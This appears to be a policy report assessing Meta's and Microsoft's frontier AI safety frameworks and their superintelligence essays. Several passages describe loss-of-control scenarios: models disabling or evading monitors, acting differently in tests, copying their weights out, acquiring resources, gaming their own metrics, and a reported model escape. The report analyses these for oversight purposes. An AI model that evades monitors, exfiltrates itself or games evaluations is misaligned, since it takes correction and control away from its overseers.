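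Microsoft had more in writing when Suleyman's essay appeared that November. Its levels for advanced autonomy start with software tasks that take a person less than an hour, then rise to a few hours' work, and then to several days' work or most expert coding. At the critical level, a model could do the whole job of AI research and development far more cheaply than people, and greatly speed it up. That level describes recursive self-improvement, and Microsoft had defined it nine months before the essay.

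Microsoft's framework gives much less detail about what the company would do with such a model. Its table requires only further review and mitigations, just as it does for a model that could help with a weapon. The safeguards it gives as examples (refusals, usage guidance, monitoring for abuse and gradual release) are mainly meant to prevent misuse by customers. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does little good if Microsoft's own researchers are asking it to build its successor. Microsoft would have to rely mostly on its general promise to pause. The levels also measure how much a model can do alone, without measuring whether it does what people want.

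Microsoft added loss of control to its list of risks in February 2026, defining it as a model undermining human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Microsoft has not set risk levels for it and says it is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. The first version of the framework listed automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, among the methods the company used where appropriate. The revised version doesn't mention this monitoring, though Microsoft may still do it.

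Meta now has the more detailed plan. It focuses on two ways a company can keep control of a model today, testing it before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, and describes how each might fail. New abilities could appear faster than staff can test for them, or a model could behave differently in tests than in use. Once deployed, it could disable its monitors or learn to behave in ways they don't detect.

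To look for these failures, Meta first runs fairly simple checks of whether the model can reliably finish software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, change its test results to suit the situation, or carry out a second, conflicting task alongside the one it was given. If the model can do any of these, Meta runs harder tests, including whether it can do the research work of a senior Meta engineer and consistently evade a monitor without detection. If Meta cannot rule out evasion with reasonable confidence, it counts the ability as present.

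Meta's framework includes a rough measure of recursive self-improvement. Meta would consider AI progress to be accelerating substantially if a model reached the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of their publication. An outsider could check much of this from public results. Meeting this threshold would lead to more analysis, not directly to a halt. Staff would write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and decide whether the model was high or critical risk.

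Meta's research list still includes the situations closest to most people's idea of an AI out of control. Among them are a model copying its own weights out of the company, a model acquiring money or computing power for its own ends, and people slowly losing the ability to understand and override AI decisions. Meta has no thresholds for these situations yet because it considers the evaluation methods too immature.

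Neither company's framework has a risk level for superintelligence. Meta's opens with the aim of bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone", yet its hardest research test is whether a system can do the work of one of Meta's senior engineers. Setting the threshold there may be reasonable, because a company should get a warning well before the worst danger arrives. If it cannot control a system that does an engineer's job, it should stop at that point. But both frameworks allow the companies to continue with enough safeguards, and neither describes safeguards that would be enough for a system far more capable than the people checking it.

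### The frameworks in use

Meta has published several reports applying its new framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found elevated risks before safeguards, particularly in chemistry and biology, and acceptable risks afterwards. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found much the same for a related model, and could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards.

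Meta made the July update available to outside developers and published a report of more than a hundred pages on it. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model without safeguards was at the high level for chemical and biological risk, and Meta could not rule out the same level for hacking. The model solved 92.9 percent of the hacking puzzles in a test called Cybench, up from 65.4 percent for the previous version, but less than 1 percent of the challenges in two harder tests. Meta took the more cautious reading of these mixed results, treating the model as high risk and adding safeguards for the new service. The model refused or safely answered 97.7 percent of the BioTIER requests, far above the pass mark.

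Another pass mark looks as if Meta could have chosen it to suit the model. For models with certain abilities, the framework gives an example limit of 50 percent on Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether AI agents act against the people they work for. The July report lists 47.7 percent for the first Muse Spark, which Meta released alongside that framework, and zero for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison. On MASK, the honesty test that xAI also uses, Meta's example minimum is 40 percent, and the first Muse Spark scored 89.1. These marks are weak safeguards because they barely constrain Meta's own models, although Meta says it may revise both.

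The misalignment score fell to 1.1 percent with Muse Spark 1.1. Over the same period, the model's score on a test of situational awareness, which measures what a model can work out about its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. The good behaviour could be due to better training or to the model becoming better at recognising tests, and these two scores are not enough to determine which. This matters because Meta rates loss of control on both abilities and tendencies, so good behaviour in tests can help keep a capable model at "moderate or lower".

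In October 2026 Meta released what it called its most capable models and "a major leap toward personal superintelligence" (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). The model card covered the main risks. Meta could not rule out that the risk of chemical and biological misuse was high before safeguards, but rated it moderate or lower with them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Developers could already use the models, but the full report, with additional safety evaluations, was to follow "soon". In its framework, Meta promises a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is loose enough to allow this delay. The commitment would have been much easier to check if Meta had promised to publish the report by the day of release.

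Microsoft's frontier framework is part of a wider programme based on its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI products. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which covers progress in 2025 and 2026, describes a central review before release, new ways of modelling threats from AI agents, a programme for emerging risks from frontier models, and evaluation partnerships with government institutes. SecurityBrief US reports that Microsoft is also helping the standards group MLCommons to broaden its tests of how well models resist misuse. Microsoft also described the three abilities it originally tracked in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

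This is evidence that Microsoft has people and procedures for the job. It doesn't show how they rated a particular model for weapons or autonomy risks, or whether a rating ever changed a release. Meta's reports are useful to outsiders because they include those details. Microsoft has promised to publish each model's risk classification, so readers can reasonably ask for it.

### How the current versions answer the six questions

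| Question | Meta, April 2026 | Microsoft, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Yes: the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Mostly: executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| What do they do? | Yes: withhold a high-risk model until safeguards reduce the risk; continue developing a critical one only on similar terms | Yes: reduce the risk to low or medium, and pause if they cannot |
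| What triggers it? | Yes for weapons, hacking and some kinds of loss of control | Yes for weapons, hacking and autonomy; no levels for loss of control or manipulation |
| How do they measure the trigger? | In part: some numbers, many of them examples that Meta may change | In part: mostly descriptions that need judgement |
| Who checks? | In part: staff, with outside experts "where appropriate", and public reports | In part: staff and internal auditors, with outside testers when staff think it appropriate |
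| What follows if they do not do it? | No penalty; employees will be able to report breaches internally | No penalty; employees can report concerns internally |

Both companies' frameworks are much better than a promise to be careful, but the standard they are measured against is low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 percent.

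The frameworks are weakest on the last two questions, and this affects even Microsoft's promise to pause. Microsoft does not commit to announcing a pause, or to telling anyone outside the company about a risk it cannot mitigate, unless regulation requires it. If executives decided that a doubtful safeguard was good enough, outsiders might see only a model released on schedule with a rating of medium.

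## Meta's "Personal Superintelligence" letter of July 2025

On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 620 words, together with an Instagram video on the same theme. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta's vision was to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. Two sentences in the letter deal directly with safety.

### A new laboratory and an earnings call

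A month earlier, Zuckerberg had told staff in a memo that he was moving all Meta's work on large AI models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune published the full text. Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, became Chief AI Officer, and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI as part of the deal to hire Wang. The memo also introduced eleven researchers, most of them from rival laboratories. Sam Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

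Meta was trying to catch up. Its Llama 4 models had done worse than expected, critics accused it of publishing misleading test scores for them, and it had repeatedly delayed the largest version. It planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, up from $28 billion in 2023.

Zuckerberg did not mention safety in the memo. He introduced the new researchers by the models and tools they had worked on, and wrote that Meta's company structure let it move "with vastly greater conviction and boldness". He named the people in charge of research and products but nobody in charge of safety, though a memo about appointments doesn't have to discuss risk.

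Zuckerberg published the July letter a few hours before Meta announced its quarterly results. Lee (2025) noted in *Meta Pivots on AI Under the Cover of a Superb Quarter* that Zuckerberg spoke first to Meta's users, then to his AI team and anyone who might join it. Investors heard much of the same text that afternoon. According to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he repeated the letter's opening almost word for word.

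Meta's shares rose 10 percent, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). The letter probably contributed little to the rise, since Meta had just reported that revenue was up 22 percent from a year earlier, with 98 percent of it coming from advertising.

### Twenty-six words on safety

Zuckerberg writes that 200 years ago, 90 percent of people grew food to survive. He says technology has since freed most people from this work, giving them more time for science, culture, relationships and enjoying life. He expects superintelligence to continue this trend, but thinks the abundance it produces may matter less than each person having an AI that helps them reach their own goals and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". He says others in the industry, whom he does not name, want to direct superintelligence centrally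 towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output".

The letter discusses safety in two sentences near the end, totaling 26 words. Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta will need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it makes open source. The next sentence begins with "Still" and returns to empowering people as much as possible.

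| Question | "rigorous about mitigating these risks" | "careful about what we choose to open source" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | "We", with no officer or team | "We", with no officer or team |
| What do they do? | Reduce risks, by unspecified means | Decide which models to release openly |
| What triggers it? | The approach of superintelligence, at no stated point | The approach of superintelligence, at no stated point |
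| How do they measure the trigger? | No measure | No measure |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody, though anyone can see which weights Meta has released |
| What follows if they do not do it? | Nothing | Nothing |

The promise to be careful about open source is slightly better because it concerns a specific decision with a visible result, but Meta could release every model or none and still say it had been careful.

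Zuckerberg does not name the "novel" concerns. He could mean a terrorist using a capable AI assistant, a system that resists its makers, or an AI companion that manipulates lonely people, and each would need different tests and safeguards. He mentions no tests and does not say who would decide whether a model was safe enough or what results would make Meta stop development. Meta's February 2025 framework covered some of these points for weapons and hacking, and he could have tied his promise to it by including a link.

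The company was far more exact with investors that afternoon. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, forecast revenue of $47.5 billion to $50.5 billion for the next quarter, a figure anyone could check three months later. An analyst asked how outsiders could tell whether Meta was making progress towards superintelligence. Zuckerberg said he would look at the quality of his staff and models, and at how fast Meta's other AI systems improved, but he gave no measure of safety. He brought up safety in an answer about open source, saying Meta had to take it very seriously and referring to "my note this morning".

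In the letter's defence, Zuckerberg was writing a short statement of purpose for the general public, and he raised the need for caution himself, even though doing so complicated a well-known Meta policy. *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, a scathing review in the AI newsletter Transformer, calls the safety lines a "glimmer of foresight".

In the letter, Zuckerberg accepted that superintelligence called for some caution, which was a change for him. Transformer cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg tells Elon Musk in 2014 that talk of the dangers of superintelligence makes little sense. In 2017, he complained in an open letter to Facebook users that people had reduced the discussion of AI to "existential fear-mongering" (Ingram, 2017, *Here's the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg's Manifesto*).

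This defence works for the risks in Meta's framework but not for loss of control, which the framework did not cover. On that risk, readers had only the letter's two sentences.

### Systems that improve themselves

Zuckerberg begins the letter by writing that Meta has begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement is slow but undeniable. This is his evidence that superintelligence is in sight. The claim called for a safety plan of its own, but he doesn't say who supervises these systems or what they may change without permission.

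On the earnings call, Zuckerberg said he had seen teams at Meta adapt Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that helped improve the Facebook algorithm, to raise quality and engagement. He said this was happening "in low volume" and doubted that the result had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

The example is more modest than the letter suggests. An agent that tunes Facebook's recommendations improves the feed, but recursive self-improvement requires an agent that produces a better agent. The example shows that AI could do useful engineering at Meta in 2025, but it is weak evidence that superintelligence was close.

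However, Zuckerberg told analysts that he wanted systems that improve themselves. He called self-improvement "a very important area of research", reasoning that a system cannot become fundamentally smarter than people if it learns only from them. He wanted a very small team to do this work, ideally one that could "hold the whole thing in their head". Such a team may well understand its system better than thousands of engineers who each know one part, but it also has fewer people who could notice a problem and object.

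Even for the Facebook agents, Meta had to decide whether an agent could deploy a change or only propose it, and which results would lead engineers to reverse a change. It also had to make sure that an agent couldn't improve its score by altering the measurements. Meta's engineers may have had good answers to these questions, and Zuckerberg could have given the main one in a sentence.

The agents' goal also matters. A few weeks earlier, Altman had used social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI. Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 5 percent and on Instagram by 6 percent in one quarter. In *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, Karpf (2025) argues that Meta is very good at finding what keeps people clicking and does not much care whether it is healthy for them.

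Zuckerberg promises a personal superintelligence that serves its user's goals, but he does not explain whether those goals would take priority over Meta's interests when the two conflict. For example, if a user asked it to help her spend less time on Instagram, Meta would lose advertising money each time it succeeded.

### The exception to open source

The letter does signal one change of policy. In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote in a longer essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". He argued, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check by running the models on much more computing power. He also thought the field was so competitive that giving away one model would not put Meta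 at much of a disadvantage.

Zuckerberg also argued in 2024 that open source would stop a few companies from concentrating power, and that Meta could afford it because it did not make its money by selling access to models (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Nick Heer compared the 2024 and 2025 texts in *The Vagueness and Vagaries of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, on his blog Pixel Envy, and found nothing about being careful or choosing what to release in the 2024 passages he quoted.

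An analyst asked Zuckerberg on the call whether his thinking had changed. He replied that it had not "particularly changed", since Meta had always released some models and kept others. He had some grounds for saying so because, as Nolan notes, he had said on a podcast in 2024 that open-sourcing AI might not be safe if its abilities changed significantly. But only people who had heard the podcast would know about that exception, and in the essay he had recommended openness as the safer choice.

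Zuckerberg never explained which part of the 2024 argument fails for superintelligence. A government with a thousand times more computing power than a terrorist group would still have that advantage if both had superintelligent models. Perhaps he had come to think that attack would be easier than defence, so a small group could do terrible damage before anyone stopped it. That would be a good reason to withhold a model's weights, but it would also affect his plan to give everyone a personal superintelligence, since people can misuse a model through an app too. Meta could monitor the app and cut off dangerous users, but then it would keep much of the power that he says he wants to put "in people's hands".

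On the call he also gave a commercial reason that is not in the letter. Some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could run them, and he wondered whether releasing them was "primarily helping competitors". Dave Lee's column, as carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), calls the letter a "critical pivot" away from open source and says the line about care mattered for the business as well as for safety.

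Meta's later releases are consistent with either motive, safety or competition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Meta's AI chief had indicated that some of the largest new models would stay proprietary. Fortune (2026) reported that when the company returned to open weights that August, it released smaller models trained from its closed one. Smaller models are less dangerous to release, and they also give less away to rivals. Outsiders could have told the two motives apart only if Meta had said in advance which test result would keep a model closed.

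### What Zuckerberg meant by superintelligence

Karpf, who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, thinks Silicon Valley repackaged artificial general intelligence as "superintelligence" because the idea had grown stale after OpenAI promoted it for a decade. Om Malik, a technology writer who has covered Facebook since it was a campus website, agrees that the word is partly marketing. In *Decoding Zuck's Superintelligence Memo*, published on om.co, he suggests that Zuckerberg chose it to make Meta's work sound superior to the artificial intelligence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

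Zuckerberg gave this view some support when he spoke to analysts about "really strong AI or Superintelligence or whatever you want to call it". But on the same call he had defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", which is stricter than the usual meaning and goes beyond most definitions of AGI. If he meant that definition, he was promising more than a renamed AGI, and Meta needed a more demanding safety plan.

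The newsletter Transformer concludes that Zuckerberg either doesn't really believe in superintelligence or doesn't understand it. A true superintelligence could automate all labour and greatly speed up science, so other executives talk about curing cancer or colonising Mars, while Zuckerberg talks about glasses that see what their wearers see and help them to be better friends. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*, similarly thinks the argument makes sense only if "superintelligence" means "cool tricks with smart glasses and LLMs and algorithmic feeds".

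Some of this criticism is unfair. Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence will speed up progress and enable discoveries nobody can imagine today, and he says he cares even more about its effect on individual lives. A person could understand superintelligence and still hold that view. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, was disappointed that Zuckerberg had not at least mentioned curing cancer, but conceded that grand promises about helping humanity can also sound hollow. Max Kesin, who works on machine learning at Meta, told Transformer that Zuckerberg is "more interesting/thoughtful internally". The newsletter also notes an argument that he understands the technology but plays it down for marketing and to appease investors.

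Transformer quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that if everyone gets a personal superintelligence, business owners will get one too, and "they will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". His objection does not depend on what Zuckerberg believes. Futurism accuses Zuckerberg of trying to have it both ways.

A woman who owns a travel agency with ten employees might ask her superintelligence, which nobody directs centrally, to help her business. It would answer customers, book hotels and write advertisements better than her staff can. If she kept all ten employees, she might have to charge more than her competitors, who would have the same help. Enough decisions like hers would automate most of the valuable work without any central plan. Her employees would have superintelligences too and might start their own businesses, but customers could ask their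 own AIs to book their holidays.

Zuckerberg told investors that every business would soon have its own AI, just as it has an email address, and that Meta was already building these agents into its advertisements. He also said that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with the people they work with or compete against. Someone facing that disadvantage would use the technology to keep up, whatever they wanted from life. The letter's contrast between empowering people and replacing them is therefore much weaker than Zuckerberg suggests.

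The judgment of the letter's two sentences on safety also depends on what Zuckerberg meant by "superintelligence". If he meant an assistant in a pair of glasses, a brief promise to be careful, backed by a policy on weapons and hacking, was thin but perhaps tolerable. If he meant AI that surpasses people in every way, he was announcing what would be the most dangerous machine ever built, and 26 words on safety were far too few. He used this stricter definition with investors on the same day, so it is fair to hold him to it.

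Karpf goes further and sees no evidence that Zuckerberg has thought any of it through. Karpf expects people to use such AI for harassment and fake pornography, and asks what Meta will do about it after cutting back its trust and safety teams. He overstates his case, because the February framework shows that people at Meta had thought carefully about some catastrophic risks. But they deliberately limited the framework to catastrophes, so it does not cover the everyday abuse he asks about.

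### What became of the earlier manifestos

Malik says Zuckerberg writes these letters to a formula with five ingredients: a question or claim about the fate of humanity, a comparison with a great change in history, an assurance that the mission comes before money, a huge commitment of resources, and a vague timetable. He finds them in the letters of 2012, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2025. The 2025 letter clearly has four of the five: it claims a "new era for humanity", draws a comparison with the farmers of 200 years ago, promises "massive infrastructure", and gives "the coming years" as its timetable. It says little, if anything, about money.

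Malik adds that each letter appeared when the company was under threat. The 2017 letter, for instance, followed the row about Facebook's role in the American election, and the 2019 letter followed a backlash over privacy. The pattern is suggestive, but a company of Meta's size is nearly always under threat, and a promise made under pressure may still be sincere. Heer more usefully looks at what the company did afterwards. He concludes that little of what Zuckerberg announces produces results, and that the language of the 2025 letter is loose enough "to provide cover for whatever the company does next".

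In his 2017 letter on building a global community, Zuckerberg wanted to connect a billion people with "meaningful" groups, when Facebook had just over 100 million in groups it called very meaningful. He set no date, and only Facebook could say which groups counted as meaningful. He also proposed that users choose their own limits for nudity, violence and profanity, with the majority in each region setting the default for everyone who made no choice. He said the company would keep improving "even if that involves building a worldwide voting system". Facebook never introduced such a system. In 2020 it set up an Oversight Board, where outside experts rule on disputed posts and users have no vote.

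The same letter contained a more practical plan to show people when fact-checkers disputed a story. Facebook worked with outside fact-checkers for about eight years. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. The reversal was only partial, because in 2017 he had already preferred adding other perspectives to banning false stories. But it shows that Meta could keep a promise for years and then withdraw it when Zuckerberg changed his mind.

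The 2019 letter is the best case for the defence because it contained a promise that outsiders could check. Zuckerberg's *A Privacy-Focused Vision for Social Networking* set out six principles, including end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and the recipient, even the company, from reading a message. WhatsApp already had it, and Meta made it the default in Messenger in 2023, nearly five years after the letter. Lovejoy (2026) writes in *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable* that the company had said for years that the work was technically difficult, but completed it anyway.

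In July 2026 a Nevada court found that Meta had probably broken state law by making false statements about Messenger's encryption and concealing what it knew of the dangers to minors. The order, reported in InternetUA's *Суд у США визнав, що Meta могла приховувати ризики шифрування Messenger* (2026), restricts what Meta may tell users under 18 in Nevada but does not require it to remove the encryption. On 3 December 2026 Meta announced that it would move Messenger Kids, its service for children under 13, into the main app, where parents will see more of what their children send and receive. KBY Technologies' *Messenger Kids Moves Into Messenger* advises parents on which parts of the app are not encrypted.

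Meta abandoned the principle on Instagram. It had offered encrypted messages there only as an option, which it withdrew on 8 May 2026. AgenciaFe's *Instagram ya no tiene el cifrado de extremo a extremo* confirmed a month later that the option was gone. Meta said very few people used it. But low use was partly Meta's own doing because, as Wicho (2026) points out in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado*, the company had left encryption off by default and had not offered it at all in many places.

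Meta did less about the other principles. Zuckerberg had promised not to keep messages or stories for longer than people wanted, and to let people communicate easily across networks. Heer found that by mid-2025 neither Facebook nor Instagram could delete old posts automatically, and Meta's apps remained largely closed to outside services. Threads, its newest network, was a partial exception. Heer also observes that nothing central to the privacy vision conflicted with targeted advertising. That may help to explain why Meta made as much progress on encryption as it did, and it gives little reason to expect safety measures that would cost Meta revenue or delay a product.

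Zuckerberg renamed the company in 2021 and announced in Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021) that it would be "metaverse-first, not Facebook-first". The metaverse is an internet that people feel they are inside. He hoped that within a decade it would reach a billion people, host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce and support jobs for millions of creators. He also wrote of supporting projects based on NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership. Meta introduced NFTs on Instagram in May 2022 and dropped them ten months later.

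The decade ends in 2031, so it is too early to say that the metaverse has missed its target, but in July 2025 it was not close. Malik put the investment at more than $50 billion, and Reality Labs, the division responsible, lost $4.5 billion that quarter on revenue of $370 million. Zuckerberg did not mention the metaverse in the letter, but he told analysts that it would still be extremely important and that, to most people's surprise, superintelligence would probably arrive before the holograms.

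Some of the money produced Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Their sales were accelerating in 2025, and the company could not make the most popular models fast enough. The glasses became the main device in the vision of personal superintelligence, so Meta did not simply abandon the 2021 letter. But Zuckerberg had insisted in that letter that the metaverse needed privacy and safety "from day one", and he did not mention privacy in 2025 when he described glasses that would see and hear everything around their wearers all day, connected to an AI that "knows us deeply".

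## Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" essay of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, about three months after Zuckerberg's letter, Mustafa Suleyman published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). Safety is central to his case, whereas Zuckerberg gave it two sentences near the end of his letter. Suleyman argued that because nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, Microsoft should build something more limited.

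### A contract that had ruled it out

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and later the start-up Inflection AI. He joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI. At the time, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes him as calling the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. A revised agreement let Microsoft pursue its own superintelligence while still working closely with OpenAI.

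Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team with the essay. He would lead it, and Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection, would be its chief scientist. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he expected the team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. He was therefore promising to limit a kind of system that Microsoft could not yet build, so the promise required the company to give up little at the time.

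He was also addressing a wary public. Hundreds of prominent people, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had called for a ban on superintelligence the month before (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

### From "no reassuring answer" to a narrower machine

Suleyman describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, a little stricter than the usual "nearly all". He expects such a system to learn how to learn, and so to keep improving. He then asks how people could contain it (secure and control it) and align it (make it "care" enough about people not to harm them).

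Passing one safety test would not show that the system will stay safe, because it would keep changing. People would have to contain and align it constantly and "in perpetuity", and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee this. He invites readers who find that overdramatic to send him a rebuttal.

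He concludes that Microsoft should build AI for particular problems, restrict its autonomy and keep it subordinate to people. He also argues that developers should prioritize avoiding harm over accelerating.

If nobody can control the stronger machine, building a weaker one makes sense only if it lacks the features that made control so hard. In Suleyman's account, these are open-ended learning and self-improvement. Building a weaker machine also protects people only from Microsoft's own system. He concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and calls this a collective action problem. He wants companies and governments to coordinate but proposes no particular rule.

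Suleyman is inconsistent about how much safety his approach provides. He writes that focused systems pose "less severe" control problems, but elsewhere he promises the benefits of science "without the 'uncontrollable risks' part" and an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box". Near the end he only hopes that it "can avoid some of the risks". He gives reasons for the weaker claims but none that would justify saying the AI "can't" open a Pandora's Box.

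He also writes that humanist superintelligence will always serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Read literally, this contradicts his starting point that nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, because a system that always serves people's interests is aligned. He may have meant that narrow systems are safe enough without a general solution. In that case, their safety depends entirely on what limits are placed on them.

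Suleyman wrote a shorter version for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion articles to newspapers. The New Zealand site interest.co.nz ran it as *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*. In the essay he wrote that Microsoft's systems "tend towards the domain specific", but in the article he says developers must focus on domain-specific superintelligence. He is looser on autonomy in the article. The essay rejects systems with "high degrees of autonomy", while in the article he wants to avoid an entity with "total autonomy", which would leave room for almost anything short of that. He also leaves out the collective action problem.

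### Containment before alignment

In January 2026 Suleyman wrote on X that his two requirements, containment and alignment, had to be met in that order, according to the news article *Microsoft AI CEO*. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote. Without containment first, he added, "alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely".

A developer aligns a model mainly through training and cannot directly see whether the training worked, but containment can hold even if it didn't. If engineers later find they got the goals wrong, they can correct the mistake only if they can still stop the system.

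Suleyman had used "containment" more broadly before he joined Microsoft. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he defined it as being able to slow down or completely stop any technology at any point in its development or use. Engineers can lock one machine in a test environment, but governments would have to act together to stop a technology that many companies sell. His interviewer suggested that his book argued for containment but also argued that it was, to some extent, impossible.

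Putting containment first sets the order of work but doesn't explain how to contain a system. Suleyman said in the essay that nobody had a reassuring answer on containment either. A useful system also has to affect the world. A medical AI with no internet connection still advises doctors, and if it is far cleverer than they are, they may follow harmful advice without noticing. Containment is therefore likely to be weakest for the most capable systems, which need it most.

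The order is still practical for present models, since engineers can test whether a model gets past its limits. The escape that led OpenAI to pause training in 2026 suggests that even this is hard. Suleyman is also willing to give up some capability for control. He told Albergotti that developers would have to do so, and called it "a very tough tradeoff". Albergotti's example is that models work with columns of numbers, while people need to control them in language they understand. An engineer could turn that into a rule, for instance by forbidding models to exchange messages that people cannot read, but Suleyman included no such rule in the essay.

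### A companion for everyone

Suleyman names a personal companion, medicine and clean energy as the three areas where humanist superintelligence will matter, though only medicine is really a distinct domain. He says the companion will help anyone who wants it to learn, act, be productive and feel supported. It will adapt to each person's life, teach students alongside their teachers, and push back when its user is making a mistake.

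An AI companion would need broad knowledge. If a man asked it whether to leave his job to look after his mother, who has dementia, a good answer would require knowledge of the disease, employment law, household budgets and the man himself. An AI system for energy would be hardly narrower, since Suleyman expects AI to help with batteries, power grids, supply chains, carbon removal and nuclear fusion.

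Suleyman could reply that these would be separate systems, since he writes of a "series of domain specific superintelligences". But the man with the companion would want it to consult the medical system about his mother, and perhaps a legal one about his job. A companion and the specialist systems it can consult would together form a general system if there were enough of them, even if no single part were general.

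A narrow domain also doesn't make a system safe. A chess program is harmless because nobody can do much damage with chess. A system that was superhuman only at designing viruses or only at breaking into computers would be just as narrow but extremely dangerous. Suleyman doesn't explain how Microsoft would tell safe domains from dangerous ones.

The name "humanist superintelligence" is also a poor fit for narrow systems. In a December interview with Bloomberg (2025), Suleyman said that people in the industry now use "superintelligence" for AI that could learn any unfamiliar task and outdo "all humans combined". A machine that surpasses doctors at diagnosis but can do nothing else falls far short of that, and of the definition used in this report. To the extent that Microsoft keeps to narrow systems, it is choosing not to build superintelligence.

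That would be a good reason to think it safer, but Microsoft does not describe it that way to recruits. In *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), a page with job openings, Suleyman says the team's mission is to build "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control". Microsoft AI also sells a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and advertises its results in software engineering.

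### What the medical evidence supports

Suleyman's best example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft AI. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published between 2017 and 2025. Suleyman co-wrote the paper.

The researchers turned each case into a dialogue. A doctor or an AI system started with two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions, ordered tests and gave a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplied the answers. If a test was not in the file, the model made up a plausible result so that the missing result would not be a clue to the diagnosis. Another model scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as correct. The researchers also estimated what the visits and tests would have cost.

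MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, and another chooses tests. A third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. The main results came from running MAI-DxO with OpenAI's o3.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
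| o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Suleyman writes that MAI-DxO reached 85 percent accuracy, while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and need many more expensive tests. But 20 percent was the doctors' average, and the best of them got 41 percent right. The version that scored 85.5 percent also cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. A cheaper version did beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost, and Suleyman could have reported that impressive result instead of combining the best figures from two versions.

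The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They attempted only the 56 newest cases and could not use search engines, textbooks or AI tools, partly because the answers were online. In practice, they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have one. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

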